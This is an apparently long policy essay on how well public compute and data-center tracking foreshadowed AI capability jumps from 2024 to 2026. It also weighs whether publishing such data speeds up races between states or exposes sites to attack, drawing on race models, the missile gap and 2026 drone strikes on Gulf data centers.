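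The outcome fell between these expectations. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, though Epoch AI lists it under April. It scores 139 on the ECI, above the 131 of the December 2024 version of Grok 2 but below the 143 that OpenAI's o1 had already reached. Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025. An analyst who relied on compute would have been right that xAI was about to join the leading developers, but wrong to expect Grok 3 to beat them.

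Satellite images would have given less warning than usual. xAI put the cluster in a former appliance factory, so there was no land clearing to spot, and the chips were running about three months after the company chose the site. Public statements gave better warning, and xAI still needed time to train a model, so a government that noticed those statements in June 2024 had about eight months before Grok 3 was released.

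American officials might not have received a formal report of the cluster, even though the 2023 executive order was still in force. The cluster was about 1% below the order's reporting threshold by the chips' 16-bit rating, but almost twice the threshold by their 8-bit rating. The order also covered plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which should have included Grok 3.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

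DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. It disclosed that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's training compute for this run was a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Even if both laws had been in full force and had applied to DeepSeek, neither would have required a report on this run.

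V3 scores 133, four points more than Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 11 times as much compute. R1 followed on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek made it by adding reinforcement learning to V3, without another large pretraining run. R1 scores 140, above OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released four months earlier, and three points below o1.

Chip purchases by DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did contain a clue. According to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek's researchers described a cluster of that size in a paper in August 2024, four months before V3. An A100 has a rated speed of 312 teraFLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization:

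- Cluster speed: 10,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
- Time for a run the size of V3: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days

So anyone who knew about the purchase could have worked out that High-Flyer had enough compute for a model like V3, more than three years before it appeared. (DeepSeek actually trained V3 on newer H800s.)

Looking only at organizations with 10,000 A100s would have narrowed the search considerably. Chinese buyers got about 198,000 A100s before the restrictions, enough for at most 19 such organizations. A government could have followed the research of all 19, but it would still have needed to look at their models to tell which one had unusually good methods. DeepSeek's V2 was a useful hint, because it came within about four points of the record in May 2024.

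The size of the V3 run was also a poor guide to DeepSeek's resources. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. That many chips would need less than two and a half days to supply the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. The estimate came after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, so it's unclear whether anyone would have produced one early enough to be useful.

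Outsiders still learn about DeepSeek's chips largely by accident. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that these could run DeepSeek's models for its customers and handle much of its later-stage training. But the allocation doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to pretrain V4.

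### OpenAI's first reasoning models

Ten days after Colossus came online, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These models reason at length before answering, which OpenAI trained them to do through reinforcement learning. The full o1 followed on December 17, 2024. It scores 143, while the version of GPT-4o OpenAI had released four weeks earlier scores 129. At the pace of progress before reasoning models, a gain of that size would have taken more than two years.

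OpenAI's total compute gave no sign of the jump. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. Annual figures could hide changes within a year, but the jump didn't depend on unusually fast growth in OpenAI's stock of chips.

The reason is that reinforcement learning started from a small base. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later stages. With the new methods, tripling compute for the later stages was at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. But when the later stages take 1% of the compute, tripling them adds only about 2% to the total, and outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by far more than that.

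Epoch AI's figures are rough, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute o1 took. Still, the reinforcement learning could have used several times more compute than in this example and been just as hard to detect from outside.

The increase in inference compute wasn't an early signal either, because most of it comes after a reasoning model is released and many people start using it. Someone inside OpenAI could have seen researchers running more reinforcement learning experiments. But experiments of all kinds used most of the company's 2024 compute, so an outsider who saw only the total wouldn't have known which ones mattered.

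Journalists gave better warning of o1-preview than compute data, which pointed to xAI in September 2024, the month OpenAI released the model. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. The report identified the right company and the right idea, though it didn't establish how well the method would work.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, each numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the pattern. Anyone who expected GPT-5 to do so would have looked for a very large cluster.

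Judging by today's records, such a run would have been difficult to finish by GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025. The largest site that Epoch AI lists OpenAI as using in early March 2025, Microsoft's Project Osmium, had about 150,000 H100e. Starting then, at 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers, the site would have needed 195 days, until mid-September, to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI could have finished sooner by using 8-bit numbers or several sites, so the records would have been a reason to doubt that such a run had taken place, but not proof that it hadn't.

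GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-4.5 scores 138, yet Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5's final training run took less compute. An analyst who had concluded that GPT-5 couldn't be much larger than GPT-4.5 might have wrongly expected it to be only slightly better. GPT-4.5, released on February 27, scores only two points above the previous record for models without reasoning and about four below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days earlier.

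In Epoch AI's rough illustration, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, the new methods could have matched its overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data to estimate it.

OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because that would have required more experiments, training data and time, and competitors such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. OpenAI chose the smaller run to improve its models faster, so the run's size wasn't evidence of a compute shortage.

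Total spending was a better guide. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute almost doubled in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A government that tracked the whole budget would have seen OpenAI's resources growing, but it couldn't have predicted a 12-point gain from that.

The same pattern held across the industry. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

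In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that developers were scaling up reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon take up a large share of their training budgets, and further gains would then require larger runs. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips, including at Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI acknowledged that the forecast could be wrong if developers ran short of training data or suitable reinforcement learning tasks.

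### GPT-6 Astra and Stargate Abilene

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company said it trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas Stargate site, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The table compares the release with the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Event | Compute in operation (H100e) |
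|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | First building running | 127,000 |
| December 24, 2025 | Second building running | 255,000 |
| May 23, 2026 | Third and fourth buildings running | 509,000 |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | 509,000 |
| September 10, 2026 | Fifth and sixth buildings running | 764,000 |

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the site's developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. OpenAI therefore had about 100,000 chips there by late December 2025. If the run needed noticeably more, it couldn't have reached full size until the next buildings opened in May.

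An analyst who assumed that the 255,000 H100e ran for 90 days at 40% utilization would have estimated 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 60% more than the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate. OpenAI hasn't released a figure to check this against, and Greg Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

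Epoch AI's estimates at the time were less accurate than those in the table. In its 2025 launch post for the database, it judged that two buildings were probably running in late September, but it now dates the second to December. According to its *Changelog*, it had also expected the third and fourth buildings to be running by April 1, 2026, but moved that date to late May after Oracle, which owns the chips, revealed that only 200 megawatts were operating. At the same time, it moved the last two buildings from July to November. Each of the original dates was two to four months too early, and for most of April the database showed about twice as much compute as OpenAI had there.

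Even so, data on the site provided useful warning. At least eight months before Astra's release, public estimates showed that the cluster was large enough for a record OpenAI run, and Epoch AI had already forecast that it would probably be used for GPT-6. The estimates couldn't show when OpenAI would release the model. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed the launch for more safety testing, so even someone who correctly estimated when training would end could have gotten the release date wrong.

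The data also couldn't show what Astra would be good at. It scores 169 on the ECI, eight points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. The earlier trend predicted a record of 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was about three months ahead of the trend but within the 90% range.

Other tests give very different impressions of the jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares it with Sol:

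| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how software operates without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench, with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

There was hardly any jump by the first measure. But Astra was seven times as successful as Sol at exploiting recent software flaws, and it was the first model OpenAI rated as reaching its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A government that had correctly predicted a large training run would still have needed to test the model to learn this.

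It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the extra compute rather than from better methods. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research, and says that earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, but outsiders don't have figures for each stage.

### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported that its ECI score of 174 was five points above Astra's and above the earlier trend.

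The public evidence doesn't link this score to an unusually large training run. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Fable 5.2 or where it trained the model. Its statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train may not cover this one.

Outsiders have had to guess the size of Anthropic's models from how they behave and what they cost. When Fable 5 came out, the software developer Simon Willison judged from its speed, price and knowledge that it was a large model, perhaps the largest from any company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less. This suggests that Fable 5.2 probably isn't much larger, but the evidence is weak because newer chips or better software could make even a larger model faster and cheaper to run.

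Anthropic's data centers showed that it had the resources for a bigger training run. Epoch AI's records list about 700,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 across sites Anthropic was using, mostly in Indiana and Mississippi. With new construction and the rental of Colossus 1, the total should have reached about 1.9 million by late September 2026. Some of that total was a forecast, and Anthropic shares one of the smaller sites with another company.

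This is about 2.7-fold growth in nine months, or nearly fourfold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute was also rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both figures would support a forecast that Anthropic's models would keep improving, but neither shows a sudden acceleration in compute that would have pointed to a score above the trend.

Automated research is another possible cause, since METR guessed that AI assistance explained most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, the acceleration came from a change in how Anthropic used its chips, and data center records wouldn't show that change.

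The jump may also matter less in practice than the score suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Which jumps leave a trace

Compute data foreshadowed capability jumps best when a developer needed to bring together more chips than it had ever used for one model, as with Grok 3 and Astra. The public had about eight months of warning in each case, counted from xAI's choice of a site for Grok 3 and from the opening of Abilene's second building for Astra. Land clearing at Abilene, 27 months before Astra, was a vaguer sign.

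Better methods can produce an equally large capability jump on chips a developer already has. o1 and R1 are both examples, as is most of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5. Compute data could show that OpenAI and DeepSeek had enough chips to try something ambitious, but many developers that achieved much less also had enough.

A new training method may not show up in compute data until developers scale it up. Reinforcement learning added little to the compute used for training at first, so compute data gave almost no warning of o1. Two years later, OpenAI combined reinforcement learning with more pretraining in its largest run, and the data center this required was easy to see. A government that misses the first demonstration of a method may still get warning of the larger models that follow, if it updates its estimate of what a given amount of compute can achieve.

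That revision matters most for developers that follow the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, five points below the record. Cunningham estimates that its pretraining took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used. That is about seven times V3's compute but only a quarter of the old American reporting threshold. Like DeepSeek before it, Moonshot came close to the frontier without a training run that reached the threshold.

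Compute data can also raise false alarms. Meta's Prometheus became the world's largest AI data center in February 2026 and again in May, and Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to pass it in July. In August, Meta's latest model scored 155 and SpaceXAI's scored 156, while the highest score in Epoch AI's data was 162, which put both about half a year behind at the current rate of progress. A government that expected the owner of the largest data center to build the best model would have been watching the wrong companies. Some of Colossus 2's chips were also serving Anthropic.

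With so few cases, one or two different choices could change the apparent success rate. The two clearest successes also involved American companies that publicized their clusters, so they are weak evidence that a government would get eight months' warning from a developer trying to hide one.

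## Whether publishing compute data helps rivals or intensifies races

The data center estimates that gave early warning of GPT-6 Astra were free for anyone to read, including rival governments. Publishing them could do harm by giving rivals useful knowledge, exposing sites to attack, or pushing competitors to move faster. A remedy for one of these harms may not reduce another. For example, leaving coordinates out of a database might make a site slightly harder to attack, but it wouldn't change the national totals that people cite when they call for faster progress.

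### What a rival could learn

Compute data show how much hardware exists and where it is, but not how to design a chip or train a model. A competitor would therefore gain far more from stolen model weights or a description of a new method.

A rival can also get much of the information elsewhere. Musk announced xAI's first Colossus cluster himself, commercial satellite images are cheap, and OpenAI made its own estimate of Anthropic's power capacity for a memo to investors. A tracker mainly saves its readers the work of combining such evidence. That would help China only modestly, because it has its own imaging satellites and analysts, but it would help a smaller state more.

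A tracker's methods may be more useful to a secretive rival than its results. Epoch AI explains which features it looks for and which building designs are hard to recognize. A government trying to hide a data center could use this to decide what to conceal. Trackers can also lose sources if a company takes down a document after learning that foreign analysts used it.

### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

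*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical form to the claim that information makes competitors take more risks. In its model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

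Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. The outcome depends on what they know:

- Neither team knows any capability, even its own: Both choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.05. But the team would win half the time anyway, and in those cases it would add a 10% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain.
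- Each team knows only its own capability: A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, because a stronger team can afford more caution. The average risk is 1/3.
- Each team knows both capabilities: The leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The average risk is 5/12.

The leader behaves this way in the last case because the other team has nothing to lose and will drop all precautions. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its score at least as high as the other team's full capability. If it leads by 0.2, it can give up at most 0.2 of its score for safety.

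The lead, Δ, has probability density (2 − Δ)/2, and the risk is 1 − Δ for leads below 1. The average risk is therefore the integral of (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 from 0 to 1, which is 5/12, or about 42%. The table shows the risk for two particular pairs of teams.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.1 and 0.1 | 45% | 0% |
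| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the close race becomes much more dangerous and the uneven one becomes safe. With these settings, close races are common enough that the information increases the overall risk. But Armstrong and colleagues found that it can reduce the risk when enmity is low and capability matters less than risk-taking. With e and µ both at 0.5, for example, the risk is about 67% if the teams know both capabilities and more than 75% if each knows only its own.

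### When openness makes a race safer

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their version, two states compete, and:

Chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × score 1) ÷ (e^(m × score 1) + e^(m × score 2))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

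When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even close competitors stay fairly careful. Information still makes uneven races safer, because the weaker state learns that it has little to gain from taking risks. In the paper's main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

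Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb, and it put far more money into the project.

It's unclear how decisive a lead in the AI race would be. DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the frontier with far less compute than their American rivals, which suggests that a lead in compute is not very decisive. It could become more decisive if AI systems take over research and developers can use extra chips to run more AI researchers.

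Compute data are also less precise than the information in these two models, where "public" means that each side knows the other's capability exactly. Epoch AI's estimates can't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025. They are much better at revealing large gaps, such as the roughly sevenfold one between the United States and China, and in both models revealing a large gap lowers the risk.

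That is only partly reassuring, because Chinese models are just months behind, so Chinese developers may not see themselves as out of the race. A state that knows it is far behind may also take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, as long as it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when rivals are very hostile. In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Governments may not behave like people playing a game, but the result is a reason to doubt that laggards will give up.

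The models also assume that both sides learn the same amount, but public trackers cover the United States far better than China. States in the models can change how careful they are during the race but can't increase their capability. In reality, a government that sees a rival's new data center can build one of its own. Publication could therefore speed up construction without making anyone less careful, a possibility neither model accounts for.

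Information may also help competitors agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Compute data could help by giving each side some evidence that the other isn't secretly preparing a much larger training run.

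The theory only weakly supports the claim that public trackers make the race more dangerous. The claim would be stronger if the data were precise and current and showed that two hostile competitors were nearly level in a race decided by a small lead.

### The missile gap

The best-known case of a race driven by poor information is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40.

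Satellite images corrected American estimates of the Soviet force. The CIA's secret Corona program first recovered film from orbit in August 1960. In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. That September, after more satellite coverage, it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

Compute trackers can prevent a similar error. Khrushchev wanted his rivals to believe he had more missiles than he did, and AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Analysts can use satellite images to check how much of a plan like Stargate its backers have built.

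Better information did not end the missile buildup, however. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, and it had added over 95% of them after learning that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its capabilities. That may be true of the race's early years, but by 1961 the American missile programs no longer depended on the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead.

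The missile gap is also a better argument for collecting information than for publishing it, because the government corrected its estimate with secret images. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. Some historians think this humiliation helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. If they are right, revealing a large gap helped lead the weaker side to take a bigger risk.

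Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of openness between close competitors. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite program but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. Speed became a priority after the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed about four months later. The closest AI equivalent to Sputnik is probably a surprisingly good model, such as DeepSeek's R1, rather than an estimate of how many chips a rival has.

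### One lead, opposite conclusions

If compute data made competitors hurry, the effect should show up in how people argue about policy. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used company roadmaps and production estimates to compare Huawei and Nvidia, the largest AI chip designers in China and the United States. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire considered a very aggressive assumption, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire concludes that export controls are working and should stay.

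Later estimates suggest that the supposedly aggressive assumption for 2025 was about right. McGuire's conclusion about the gap still holds because it didn't depend on a lower figure. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 matches the 4%.

Others treat the American lead as a reason to go faster. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, cite Epoch AI's finding that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. They call the lead fragile and want democracies to build data centers more quickly. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China but that its models lead by a matter of months. He urges Americans to pull ahead.

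Parrack starts from a similar figure, a 9-to-1 advantage, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the United States has enough of a lead to slow frontier research while it improves safety and security. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could use part of its advantage for safety without falling behind. Under the same relationship, the tenfold gap that the Institute for Progress projects would make research more than three times as fast, which would strengthen Parrack's argument.

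These writers disagree more about what to do with the lead than about its size. McGuire wants to preserve it, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want to extend it, and Parrack wants to use up some of it. This makes it hard to predict how a new estimate would affect policy. A report that China was catching up could support tighter controls, faster construction or a search for an agreement.

There is also little sign that published compute data determines how governments respond to foreign competition. According to McGuire, the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025 partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. Public evidence on chip performance and production already suggested that Huawei was not.

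Even so, a figure that persuades one country to speed up can affect its rival too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Trackers can't control how people use their numbers, but they can make misuse harder by stating clearly what a ratio compares and how uncertain it is. The three-quarters figure, for instance, comes from Epoch AI's older and much less complete dataset.

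### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

Data centers have already been attacked. On March 1, 2026, drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data center research group, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. AWS said that drones hit the two UAE sites directly, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). A drone that landed nearby damaged the Bahrain site. The strikes also cut power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage.

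Tom's Hardware reports that Iran said it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, also judges it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, partly because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise.

The Iranian news agency Tasnim then listed about 30 locations linked to American technology companies as new targets, according to Euronews (2026). On April 3, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) values at $30 billion. In July, the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

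Amazon later confirmed serious damage but not that claim. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by mid-September the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage at several of its zones (separate groups of data centers). AWS also could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones.

None of these reports suggests that Iran used a public compute tracker. The March strikes disrupted general services such as storage and databases, and a list of the largest AI sites would have been little help in finding ordinary cloud facilities. Tasnim's list came after the strikes, so it doesn't show how Iran chose its first targets.

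The Stargate video is the most direct evidence on whether hiding a location helps. According to The Next Web (2026), it opens with a blurred satellite view of the site, then switches to sharp night-vision footage. On-screen text reads, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The video is propaganda, but it shows that blurring a public map did not keep Iran from finding a large campus.

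A state that has satellites or can buy satellite images can find a gigawatt site without a tracker. But it might learn from a tracker which of several similar buildings holds the most valuable chips, which company uses them, and when the next building will open. An image that marks the cooling units and substation would help an attacker more than a location alone, because attacking that equipment could disable a data center without destroying its chips. Armed groups without trained analysts would gain the most from such details.

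### Deterrence that depends on visible data centers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the vulnerability of data centers can deter states from racing for dominance in AI. In its account, a state on the verge of building AI far beyond its rivals' would threaten their survival, so they would sabotage the project. They might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and later attack the data centers themselves. If every state expects this, none can gain by racing. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

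Rivals can deter a project in this way only if they can find out about it in time, and large data centers are hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to build data centers away from cities, agree on how they would escalate, and make their projects transparent enough for rivals to tell threatening projects from ordinary ones. Public compute data could support this arrangement by giving all sides the same basic information.

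Compute data are not good enough for the decisions that would depend on them. They can show a cluster's size but not what its users are doing with it, and the largest cluster doesn't always belong to the leading developer. Mistaking a large site for the leading AI project would lead an analyst to publish a bad forecast, but it could lead a government to attack the wrong building. If a developer made a breakthrough on chips it already had, rivals might see nothing in the data that would prompt them to act.

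The Gulf strikes don't test this kind of deterrence, because Iran was fighting a wider war, not trying to stop a particular AI project. They show that drones can put large commercial data centers out of action for months. Stopping a developer with sites in several countries would be much harder, because the developer could move its work to another site.

### Delay, aggregation and confidential sharing

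Trackers differ in what they publish. Epoch AI presents its data as a resource for policymakers, researchers and the public, and lets anyone reuse them with credit. Its newer database names Chinese sites such as Horinger, while its older dataset withholds the names of many Chinese systems. Withholding names makes it harder for a company to tell which of its documents the analysts used, but it also makes the entries harder to check. SemiAnalysis sells its most detailed data to subscribers, which limits casual readers more than a foreign intelligence service that can find a way to buy access.

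Delaying publication protects recent information but makes it less useful as a warning. Observers of Stargate Abilene had about eight months' warning of Astra. A three-month delay would have cut that to about five months, and a one-year delay would have left none. Even a one-year delay would not have hidden the site, because the buildings would still have been there when the data came out. Trackers could give governments current figures and the public older ones, if they trusted those governments to use the current figures well.

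Aggregating compute data does more to hinder attackers than to slow a race. A tracker could publish totals for each country or company, without coordinates or marked images, and the data would still support most policy arguments. But people also use those totals to argue for moving faster, so aggregation does little about racing. It also makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI could correct its opening dates for Abilene only because it had published a specific claim about that site.

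Confidential sharing would let officials see details that companies won't publish, such as which developer uses which cluster. The Defense Production Act already protected the confidentiality of answers to the 2024 US survey. But fewer people can challenge a secret estimate. In the late 1950s, officials with access to classified intelligence exaggerated Soviet strength, and only a new source of evidence proved them wrong. A government that relies on confidential compute data would need a second team to check its estimates, and could also compare them with public ones.

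Two rival governments trying to slow AI development together could also exchange figures for their largest clusters without publishing them. This would give each some assurance about the other without giving attackers new information. But each would still have to verify the other's figures, and neither could be sure the other had listed every site.
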